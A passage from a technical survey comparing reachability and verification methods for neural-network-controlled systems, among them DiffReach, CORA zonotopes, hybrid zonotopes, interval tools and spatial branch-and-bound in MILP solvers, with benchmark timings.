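Information can also be lost between the plant and network analyses. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, explain that tools such as CROWN-Reach turn the Taylor model into intervals before bounding the network, which discards the relations between state variables. Their tool, DiffReach, uses linear polynomials throughout. A linear Taylor model is equivalent to two parallel linear bounds, so the network's bounds can take the same form if the upper and lower bounds share a slope. On a 72-dimensional model of six linked quadrotors, DiffReach computed 100 steps in about 0.2 seconds. In the position variables, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulations.

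CORA builds its sets from *zonotopes*. A zonotope is the set of points given by a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. A linear map turns one zonotope into another exactly, so there is no wrapping. For the linearised pendulum, a zonotope would give the true angle radius of 0.014 at step 25, whereas boxing at every step gives 0.510. A *polynomial zonotope* also allows products and powers of the factors, so it can represent curved sets. It suits vehicles that turn, if the number of states is moderate.

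The hybrid zonotopes of Siefert and colleagues are closest to OVERT, because both methods use piecewise-linear approximations and binary variables. On a pendulum benchmark with a small initial set, their method took 312 seconds, while CORA and two similar tools, JuliaReach and POLAR, each took less than one second. When Siefert and colleagues widened the range of initial angles to 0 to 1, their method took 40 minutes but was the only one to finish with usable sets. The sets from CORA, JuliaReach and NNV diverged, and POLAR stopped after seven steps.

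In that comparison, the other tools kept their settings from the small problem, although Siefert and colleagues looked for better ones and found none. Splitting the initial set can help the other tools succeed, as NNV did once the set was divided into 160 parts. Simplifying the sets every three steps took up more than 96 per cent of the hybrid zonotope method's running time, so a faster simplification would make the method considerably faster. Hybrid zonotopes also suit plants with logical rules. Siefert and colleagues applied them to an aircraft collision-avoidance system that switches between nine networks, and found a violation in 0.8 seconds after 2.8 seconds of preparation.

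Interval methods need the least computation per step. immrax bounds each state variable separately and restarts from the resulting box, so it handles the 12-state airplane but suffers from wrapping. It failed on the navigation benchmarks even with the initial positions divided into a 15 × 15 grid. In Shen and Chou's tests on a continuous-time quadrotor, up to 95 per cent of immrax's results had infinite volume because of numerical overflow. Intervals are a sensible first attempt when the state has many dimensions and the safety margin is wide.

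### Leaving the nonlinear terms in the problem

A verifier can also keep the nonlinear functions and tighten their bounds as it searches. Shi and colleagues (2025), cited by Akinwande and colleagues, do this by extending branch-and-bound for neural networks from ReLUs to general nonlinear functions, including sigmoid and tanh. Their method splits the input range of any such function and estimates the benefit of a split by propagating linear bounds directly from that function to the input.

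With the same idea, a verifier could treat the plant's sine as one more operation in the network. Each split would produce new bounds on the true function, so the method would need no grid, and no fixed segments would limit the final tightness. The third version in CLIPPER's relaxation test also used the library's linear bounds, but without splitting, so the test does not show which approach would finish a proof first.

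The MILP solvers Gurobi and SCIP now also accept nonlinear functions such as sines and exponentials, so a user can write v = sin θ in the query instead of building an enclosure. The solver starts from linear bounds over the current range of θ. If its solution violates the equation, it splits the range and computes tighter bounds on each part, which is called *spatial branch-and-bound*. For the pendulum on [1, 1.2], the starting bounds could be the secant and tangent of the one-segment enclosure, and each halving of the range would reduce the gap to about a quarter of its previous size.

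This approach removes the need to choose a segment count and refines the sine only where the search requires it. ReLUs still need binary variables, so it would not reduce the part of the problem that usually takes longest. The bounds are also internal to the solver, which makes them harder for a separate program to check.

Gurobi can handle such functions with spatial branch-and-bound, introduced for them in version 11, or replace them with fixed piecewise-linear approximations. Users need to choose carefully because an approximation may cross the true curve, in which case an UNSAT answer proves nothing about the original plant. No published study seems to have timed either solver's nonlinear mode against OVERT or OvertPoly on a closed loop, although the experiment would be simple, since only the bounds on the plant would change and the controller's encoding would stay the same.
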